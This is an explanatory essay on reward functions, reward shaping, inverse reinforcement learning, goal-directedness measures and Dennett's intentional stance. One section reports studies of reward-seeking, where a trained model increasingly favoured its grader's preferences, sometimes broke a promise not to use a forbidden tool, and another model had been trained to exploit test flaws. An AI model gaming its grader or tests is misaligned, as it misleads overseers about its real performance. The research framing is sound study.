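With γ = 0.9, cheese on the first step adds 10 to the return and cheese on the third step adds 8.1. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting in that state and following the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated what is now called the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if Sutton and McCarthy were both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three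 Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call the hypothesis one of their field's dogmas.

Abel and Ho treat rewards only as a notation for preferences among policies. Each policy's value is its expected total reward, and these values rank the policies. On this view, the reward hypothesis is true only if, for every ranking that could count as a goal, some reward function produces it.

### What rewards cannot express

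In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who wants a learning agent to do a task. The agent maximises whatever reward the designer gives it. In the simplest case, the task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. They prove that some tasks have no such reward function.

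Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. Suppose a mouse runs back and forth between two rooms, each with a red lever and a blue lever. Whichever lever it pulls, it then goes to the other room. Alice wants it to pull a different colour in each room, so there are two acceptable policies: red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse. Let x be the reward for a pull in the first room and y the reward for a pull in the second, with a subscript for the colour. A mouse that starts in the first room and always pulls colour i there and colour j in the second has the value

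V(i, j) = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

It follows that

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

because each side contains all four rewards once. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value v, the left side is 2v. The two policies on the right must then also add up to 2v, and since neither can exceed v, each equals v. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

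*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward function exactly when we can list permitted actions for each state so that the set consists of all the policies that keep to the lists. A Markov reward therefore cannot make the right choice in one state depend on the choice in another, as "always go in the same direction" requires. It also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal as well.

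Tasks that no reward function can capture are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some sets had no matching reward function, and this happened more often as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know which environment an agent will be in before writing its reward function.

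In another example from Bowling and colleagues, Alice cares what Bob would do in a room he never enters. No reward can express this, since policies that differ only in that room lead to the same experiences. The paper rules out such preferences by assuming that policies with the same results are equally good. That assumption is reasonable for most tasks, but people do seem to have goals of this kind, such as wanting to be someone who would never betray a friend, even if the occasion never comes.

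### The fifth axiom

Bowling and his co-authors also worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four utility axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and one could reward each step by how much it adds to the history's utility. But computing that reward could require remembering the whole history. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

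Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the gamble A with that step added at the beginning. The axiom requires that adding t shrinks the difference between any two gambles by the same factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

To state this without numbers for utility, we can move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + γ(t). Writing γ for γ(t), we get an indifference between two gambles:

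1/(1 + γ) (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ) (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A

Suppose a woman may have to wait an hour before a concert or a lecture. If γ = 1, both gambles are coin tosses. In one, she either waits and then hears the concert or hears the lecture at once. In the other, she either waits and then hears the lecture or hears the concert at once. The axiom requires her to be indifferent between the two gambles because they give her the same chance of waiting and the same chance of hearing the concert. If γ is less than 1, waiting reduces how much she cares which event follows, and the odds change to compensate.

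Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward function r and discount function γ represent them, with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The discount can vary from step to step, so the theorem covers tasks that end as well as tasks that go on forever.

Under the fifth axiom, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference between two futures, but cannot reverse it. The lever task breaks this rule because the better choice in the second room is whichever colour wasn't chosen in the first. Someone who likes a varied diet breaks it too, if having curry yesterday makes them prefer pasta today. The usual remedy is to include more information in the state. If the state records which lever the mouse last pulled, a reward of 1 for changing colour expresses Alice's task. But if the state records the whole history,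 the trivial utility functions become possible again.

Other goals conflict with the original four axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping expected complaints below one a day. Driving a fast route all day causes 1.5 complaints on average and driving a slow route causes 0.5, so the company must choose the slow one. If the taxi stays parked half the time, both figures halve, so both routes meet the limit and the company prefers the fast one because it earns more. This reversal violates the independence axiom. One response is to give the agent several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that these can characterise every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. As Bowling et al. note, this approach requires giving up at least one axiom.

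None of these restrictions favours a particular goal. As with utility functions, negating every reward reverses all the preferences. The reversed preferences also satisfy the fifth axiom with the same γ, because the axiom only requires certain indifferences, which reversal leaves unchanged. So no strict preference between policies is common to all reward functions.

### When two reward functions express one goal

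Doubling every reward obviously leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much less obvious change that also does so. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add this to its reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

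[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

If γ is below 1 and any final state has potential 0, every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels with its neighbour. The additions therefore change the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. This change is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies from any given state stays the same.

Suppose a mouse lives in a row of three places, and the run ends when it reaches the cheese in place 3. It can go left or right, but going left from place 1 leaves it where it is. The table gives the original rewards and two altered versions for γ = 0.9, each with the potentials of places 1, 2 and 3 in order.

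| Move | Original reward | Potentials 0, 5, 0 | Potentials 9, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 (cheese) | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −5 | −1.9 |
| Stays at 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

The best policy in all three cases is to run right. From place 1, this earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the first altered version. Under the second it earns 0, but any other policy earns less.

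Programmers add rewards like these to speed up learning, since an agent that gets no feedback until it reaches the cheese may take a long time to find it. Bonuses of other forms can change which behaviour is best. If the mouse received 4.5 for each move from place 1 to place 2 and lost nothing for going back, running back and forth forever would earn about 23.7, while going to the cheese would earn 13.5. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the Ng, Harada and Russell paper, describes a real case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point. Ng and colleagues proved that any change to the rewards that does not come from a potential, other than a positive linear change, can alter the best policy in some environment.

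If goals are preferences among policies, the three columns of the table express the same goal. This remains true however we rearrange the passages between the three places, because the cancellation does not depend on which moves are possible. A mouse that wants food and a mouse that wants warmth prefer different policies once the cheese and the heater are in different places, but no rearrangement of the passages would make these three mice prefer different policies.

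### Ends and means

Reward functions seem to offer a neat account of terminal goals. Reward measures how good a step is in itself, whereas value also includes what the step leads to. In the original column of the table, place 2 has a value of 10 although reaching it earns no reward, so being there is only a means to the cheese.

The altered columns show that this account depends on the notation. In the last column, the mouse gets no reward for reaching the cheese, only penalties for delays and wrong turns. It ranks all policies in the same way as the original mouse, although it would be natural to describe this mouse as wanting to avoid mistakes and the original as wanting cheese. Wiewiora (2011) found a similar equivalence in learning. A learner that receives the extra rewards makes the same updates as one that does not receive them but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates.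 So something that looks like an additional terminal goal in the first learner is a belief about means in the second. Preferences among policies are therefore not enough to determine which goals are terminal.

Confusing ends with means can still have serious practical consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, an AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

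Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε, and a successful attempt takes the agent to an instrumental state with reward −1. There it can stay or move on to a terminal state with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. The agent's task is to maximise its average reward per step. With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

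Suppose someone mistakenly gives the instrumental state a reward of 5 because it leads to something good. Going around the cycle then appears to earn 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state appears to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

The theorem behind this example concerns mistaken rewards that mix true reward with value:

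(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

If the share β stays above some fixed positive number, however small, the agent will do as badly as possible once M is large enough and ε is small enough. Using value as a potential is harmless because the agent gives back the credit for a state when it leaves that state. Here the agent keeps the credit and can earn it again by staying there.

This mistake can arise when a program learns rewards from human choices. People comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but a common learning method assumes they judged only what happened within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips are single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the method learns value instead of reward. They designed the three-state environment to make the consequences severe, and they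 do not prove that realistic environments behave the same way. They expect trouble where the best states are hard to return to and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in.

Mistaking value for reward could also produce false evidence for a universal terminal goal. If many agents protect themselves only because survival helps them achieve other goals, a method that makes this mistake would wrongly identify survival as a terminal goal for all of them.

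### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. An old difficulty, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) credits to Ng and Russell, is that if every reward is 0, every policy has a return of 0 and is therefore optimal. This all-zero reward function fits the behaviour of the mouse, the thermostat, the paperclip maximiser and every person.

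A reward function can fit an agent's behaviour without being its goal. The zero reward fits every agent because it ranks all policies equally, so it has the logical form that a universal goal requires. But a mouse that prefers cheese to no cheese does not rank all policies equally. Watching it run to the cheese shows only that this policy is among the best by the mouse's standards, not how it ranks the others. Under the zero reward, the mouse would also have nothing to achieve, since it could never do better or worse. Indifference is therefore not a universal goal, and a definition of a goal has to require more than a fit with behaviour.

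One could also assume that an agent sometimes takes each of its optimal actions. The zero reward would then fit only agents that sometimes take each available action in every state, so it would not fit a mouse that always runs right. Maximum entropy goal-directedness instead avoids the problem by measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour.

Agents that make mistakes present a harder problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all the agent's skills and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. In particular, these three pairs fit any policy π:

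- a reward of 0 everywhere, and a planner that follows π whatever the rewards are;
- a reward of 1 for each action that π would take and 0 for any other, and a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of those rewards, and a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to identify the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. Any pair that fits π can be used to compute π, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three pairs above add only a few instructions to π, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing both the reward function and the planner's response to it also adds very little. For example, describing a thermostat as competently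 keeping the room near twenty degrees is about as simple as describing it as trying to keep the room far from twenty and always choosing the worst action for that purpose.

The researchers also argue that the pair people would find reasonable is more complicated than the simplest pairs, because it has to specify the exact size of each human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the shortest. The problem of reversed rewards is more robust, because it arises in any language that can express a minus sign briefly.

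If we set no limits on how an agent plans, universal goals are too easy to find. We could say that every agent wants to survive and blame reckless acts on bad planning, or that every agent wants to die and blame its survival on bad planning. For either claim to rule anything out, we need independent limits on how badly an agent can plan. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone cannot supply these limits, and that people who agree about each other's mistakes must share assumptions about what is rational. Their proof concerns an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state but cannot look inside it. More experiments on behaviour would not help that observer, but looking inside the agent might, for example by opening a thermostat and finding a dial set to twenty degrees.

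### Whether trained agents want reward

Engineers now train many AI systems with rewards, so getting reward is another candidate for a goal that all these systems share. This could mean that each system's goal is whatever its designers rewarded, or that its goal is the reward signal itself.

The first of these claims is often false. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Even when systems learn the intended goals, the claim shows only that those goals share a form, since one system could learn to make paperclips and another to destroy them.

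*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the view that trained agents generally want the reward signal. It counts an agent as wanting reward if the agent reliably prefers reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes led to that action, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no obvious reason to press it, because the training never strengthened a desire for button presses. It may even avoid the button, since pressing it could change the robot so that it no longer clears rubbish.

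A common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching red objects, training also favours agents that want to reach them. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success, but people mostly want other things. De Font Reaulx proposes that reward signals serve as evidence about what is valuable. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before receiving any new reward.

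Turner's argument shows that wanting reward does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. It is weaker as a prediction about current AI systems, and he writes that he had not yet analysed language models, which first learn from large amounts of text. These models can represent reward and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen their reasoning about both if that reasoning leads to high scores.

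Højmark, Scheurer and their co-authors at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested for this directly. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded one style of code and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how much more often the model used a style when it believed the grader preferred it. This difference tended to grow during a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Comparisons between other authorities showed only small differences. Late in the run, the model's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task also strongly affected whether it kept a promise not to use a forbidden tool.

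To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The difference in favour of the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This is good evidence that reward training can make a system try to satisfy its grader, but it does not show that all such training does. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open language model, and did not find the effect.

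The test also does not show that reward is a terminal goal for o3. A model might please its grader because it values reward itself, or because it expects that low scores would lead its developers to change its other goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training could favour related motives, such as wanting developers to reinforce each action or to deploy the system, regardless of reward. These motives could produce similar behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards.

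Even if every trained system wanted reward for its own sake, each would most naturally want its own reward. Their goals would then be alike only in form, like those of two mice competing for one piece of cheese.

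## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

If behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's true reward function, there may be no hidden fact to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing the goal to it helps us predict its behaviour.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we find out what it is made of and apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. A thermostat, for example, will turn off the boiler once it "believes"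 that the room is warm enough. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

This seems to give goals to too many things. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would not move, so attributing this belief and desire to it gives us no new predictions. By contrast, assuming that a chess computer wants to win narrows its many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

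The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Suppose Martians could predict our movements particle by particle. They would not need to ascribe goals to us, just as an engineer does not need to ascribe them to a thermostat, so whether we have goals might seem to depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett answers that the Martians could calculate the finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but might not notice that countless other movements, by other people, would have affected the market in the same way. Dennett thinks we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. He accepts that two interpretations of one person might work equally well, and that nothing further would then make one of them correct.

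### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. If the two descriptions start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

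Each probability on the right is an average over many candidates, such as agents with different goals. The researchers tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. Each candidate agent headed for a balloon, with occasional mistakes, while the candidate devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move. The calculation classed the triangle as a device when it ran in circles. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a device would hardly ever have reached it.

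The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The device description was much more probable than the agent description when agents could never change their goals, but the agent description was favoured by an even larger margin once the researchers allowed occasional changes. The triangle that ran in circles would also have looked more like an agent if running in circles had been on the list of possible goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

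### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Agents make mistakes, so they can't predict what a system with that goal would do by assuming that it always chooses the best action. Instead, they consider every level of success possible in the environment, and for each level they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible (the maximum entropy policy). This way, they assume nothing about the agent except its goal and its competence.

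For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β u(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β u(s, b))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, u(s, a) is the expected utility of that action, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β represents competence. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. A negative β makes the worst actions the most likely. In a sequence of decisions, u(s, a) also includes the utility the agent can expect from its later choices, made with the same competence.

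The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π with respect to a utility function u is then

MEG(π, u) = max_β E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts each action, and the second measures how well a random guess does. We choose the β that makes the goal's predictions most accurate.

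In the researchers' main example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if not. A model with competence β predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability

q = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

Its average log probability is 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression is 0.8/q − 0.2/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.8, so the best model simply matches the mouse. Since q/(1 − q) = e^2β, we need e^2β = 4, which gives β = ln 2. The score is

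0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln(1/2) = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction has q = 1 and an average log probability of 0, so the score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

The score fits a standard that Dennett proposed in *Real Patterns* (1991) for whether a pattern is real. In his example, listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits, but if the dots form black bars with a few stray specks, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. Because the mouse usually goes to the cheese, someone who knows where the cheese was each time can record 1,000 of the mouse's choices in about 722 bits instead of 1,000. The saving of 0.278 bits per choice is the score of 0.19 in different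 units.

In general, the score lies between 0 and the sum of ln n over all decisions. A rock has only one option, and ln 1 is 0, so it always scores 0. A thermostat that decides once a minute whether to heat could score up to 998 in a day. The score measures how much evidence the behaviour gives for a goal, and a system that makes more decisions can give more evidence. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that the thermostat wants warmth more than the mouse wants cheese.

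### Opposite goals and unreachable ones

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so it should not affect a measure of goal-directedness. It does not affect this one, because doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves all the predictions the same. If β were fixed at 1, the scale would matter. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though only the scale had changed.

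The same reasoning applies if we multiply the utilities by a negative number, because β can be negative too. A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 therefore also scores 0.19 for the function that values cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely a system's results are to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to happen by chance as consistent success. They add that we could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

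Anyone looking for a universal goal needs that minus sign. Without it, a paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser get the same score for paperclips, so every agent could score highly for some outcome even if half of them were trying to prevent it.

A system scores zero for a goal that it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does changes its chance of getting cheese, every policy achieves the same expected utility. The most random policy that achieves that utility is to choose completely at random, which predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than a random guess. A football fan may badly want their team to win, but if they cannot influence the match, they score zero for this goal.

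On this definition, a universal goal must concern something every agent can influence. This excludes the cheese in one particular maze and most other specific states of the world. Each agent's own survival is a more promising candidate, but agents that each want their own survival share only the form of a goal.

### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The agent receives a reward of 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 on any other square.

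In one experiment, goals predicted a policy's moves less well as the moves became more random. The researchers tested policies that moved at random a proportion ε of the time, and scored how well the environment's reward predicted their moves. The score was 2.4 with ε = 0.1, 0.20 with ε = 0.5, and below 0.01 from ε = 0.7 upwards. The researchers also trained a small neural network to find the utility function of the agent's position that best predicted its moves. The score for that function fell from 26.1 with ε = 0.1 to 2.9 with ε = 0.5 and 0.09 with ε = 0.9.

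In the other experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the researchers made its task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a single goal square, the function found by the network did slightly worse than the true reward, because the search does not always find the best function. Across the experiments, an optimal policy scored 37.8 for the original reward, but one with 10% random moves scored only 2.4. This is probably because the model assigns lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, whereas random moves are just as common at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. The measure can therefore give a low score to an agent that has the goal but does not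 make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

The true reward scored much lower with several goal squares than with one, because more policies do well on an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The best function found still scored high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that valued only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did. With four goal squares, the measure therefore scores a narrower goal above the one for which the policy was optimal.

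If an agent's goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour, a universal goal is harder to find. Broad goals such as "food" are the easiest to share, but if one agent always eats cheese and another always eats bread, "cheese" and "bread" predict what they do better than "food" does.

### Means that look like ends

The most important result for terminal goals is what MacDermott and colleagues call the pseudo-terminal goals theorem. Let D be an agent's decisions, T an outcome it may care about, and S something that happens in between. Suppose that D affects T only through S, so that once we know S, knowing D tells us nothing more about T. Write MEG_T for the agent's highest score over all utility functions of T, and MEG_S for its highest score over all utility functions of S. Then

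MEG_T ≤ MEG_S

The proof turns any utility function of T into one of S. Give each value s of the intermediate outcome the average utility of what follows it:

u_S(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) u_T(t)

Because the decisions affect T only through S, the probabilities P(t | s) are the same whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under u_S as under u_T, and the two functions make the same predictions. So for each goal concerning T, some goal concerning S predicts the agent's behaviour equally well, and other goals concerning S may predict it better.

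Suppose a mouse wants only to end its hunger, which happens with probability 0.9 if it eats the cheese and 0.1 if it does not. If ending hunger is worth 1, u_S is 0.9 for eating the cheese and 0.1 for not eating it. This is a rescaled version of the function that values cheese for its own sake. If the hungry mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, it scores 0.19 both for ending hunger and for cheese. A mouse that loves cheese and is never hungry would have the same score for cheese if it behaved the same way.

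A means can also score higher than the end it serves. Suppose a mouse can go to cheese, to bread or to an empty corner. It cares only about ending its hunger, which either food would certainly do, but out of habit it always goes to the cheese. The best prediction from hunger alone gives cheese and bread a probability of 1/2 each, so the score is ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) = 0.41. A goal that values cheese above bread predicts every choice and scores ln 3 = 1.10. Judged by these scores, the mouse wants cheese for its own sake much more clearly than it wants to stop being hungry.

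The theorem seriously weakens any behavioural test for a universal terminal goal. If a person, a mouse and a paperclip maximiser are each standing on a railway line as a train approaches, each will step aside, because it can achieve nothing later if it is dead or destroyed. Stepping aside affects the person's plans, the mouse's next meal and the number of paperclips only through survival. All three score the maximum of 0.69 for survival, as would an agent that valued survival for its own sake. An observer who saw only such emergencies could conclude that survival was a terminal goal of every agent, although none of these three had it.

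Dennett's rules of interpretation have a similar weakness. Dennett tells us to begin by attributing to a system the desires it ought to have, which for people are survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Naming one of these normally ends questions about why someone wants something, much as avoiding pain did in Hume's example. If the resulting predictions succeed, that is good evidence that people pursue these things, but not that they want them for their own sake, since the predictions would often succeed just as well if some of these desires served other desires.

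The theorem doesn't apply where an action can affect the final outcome in some other way, as when a paperclip maximiser could gain paperclips by melting itself down. Behaviour in such situations can show which goals are ends and which are means, and experimenters can create these situations on purpose. For example, they could offer the two mice cheese that no longer satisfies hunger. The hungry mouse would stop going to the cheese once it discovered this, while the other mouse would carry on.

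MEG by itself doesn't do this, because it covers only the situations a system actually gets into. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that studying behaviour after deliberate changes might separate true goals from ones that merely accompany them, but leave this to future work.

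### The choice of variables

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so a measure based on prediction must exclude trivial goals. MEG does this only if we choose suitable variables. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, we can again assign 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to anything else. If the system's policy is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random, that policy is then the only optimal one. As β grows, the model gives a probability approaching 1 to everything the system does, so the first logarithm in the formula approaches 0 and the score reaches its upper limit. A clockwork mouse that always goes left, right, right, left scores 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, for carrying out this sequence, and a real mouse that finds its way through four junctions to some cheese can't score higher for the goal of reaching the cheese.

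The toy's score will usually be much lower if utility can depend only on whether it reaches the cheese. The result therefore depends on which variables we choose. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would tell us little. They also warn that a system may seem to have no goal if we leave out the variable its goal is about, so a low score means only that the chosen variables give little evidence of a goal.

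The observer has even more freedom if the system's beliefs are unknown. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) treat a goal as an event that the system tries to bring about at least once. The observer can combine the goal with any beliefs about how the surroundings respond to the system's actions. The researchers prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some such combination if and only if it is deterministic. A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic policies, so if it is optimal, each of them is too. For a deterministic policy, the observer can always ascribe the belief that any departure from it would permanently rule out success.

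The event in this construction could be anything. We could say that a mouse running to the cheese wants more paperclips and believes they will appear only if it runs exactly as it does. The same explanation works for every deterministic system, so both paperclips and their absence would be universal goals. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such explanations are ever useful, but say they do not yet have a way to rank explanations by quality. They suspect that limits on a system's memory and computing power may provide one.

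Dennett's rule for beliefs is a partial remedy. Under this rule, we assume that a system believes the relevant truths its experience has exposed it to, and we ascribe a false belief only if we can explain how it arose. Nothing in a mouse's life would explain false beliefs about paperclips, so we should not ascribe them to it. MEG has a similar restriction because it calculates expected utilities from how the environment really works. This is reasonable for an animal in a familiar maze, but it can give wrong results for a system that is badly mistaken about its surroundings.

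### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise measures of this kind with their example of a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so even a mouse that wanders at random behaves optimally. They conclude that, unless we qualify the definition, every agent is directed towards anything it can't influence. This is a good objection to equating goal-directedness with optimal behaviour, but it doesn't apply to MEG, which gives the mouse a score of zero.

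Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate this reply. They point out that zero is also the highest score that any behaviour could have in the empty maze, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but a score of zero means that the goal predicts no better than chance, so none of the behaviours is directed at the cheese at all. The more serious problem is that a mouse searching desperately for cheese that isn't there also scores zero. We would normally say that it wants cheese, because we expect it to eat any that it finds. A measure confined to the empty maze cannot take this into account. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Everitt and others that might help in such cases. It first estimates what a system can do and then measures how fully the system uses those abilities for a given task.

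In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If we record only whether the mouse falls in, the mouse cannot affect the outcome and scores zero. If we also record the side from which it falls in, a mouse that always turns left gets the maximum score for falling in from the left. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that whether this mouse has a goal depends on what we take to exist in its world. So the choice of variables matters even when the system's own actions are not among them.

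They also ask how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached, such as winning a tennis match and winning it in under an hour. The pseudo-terminal goals theorem gives a partial and rather unwelcome answer. Whether a player wins quickly, wins slowly or loses determines whether they win, so their actions affect winning only through that more detailed outcome. The measure therefore never scores "wants to win" above the best goal that also mentions time, even for a player who never thinks about the clock. An observer could subtract a penalty from the score for each added detail, but would have to decide how large to make it.

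The last objection is that MacDermott and colleagues represent a system and its surroundings as a diagram of causes without loops. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that two mice watching each other while competing for one piece of cheese create a loop, because each decision depends on the other. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can deal with such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

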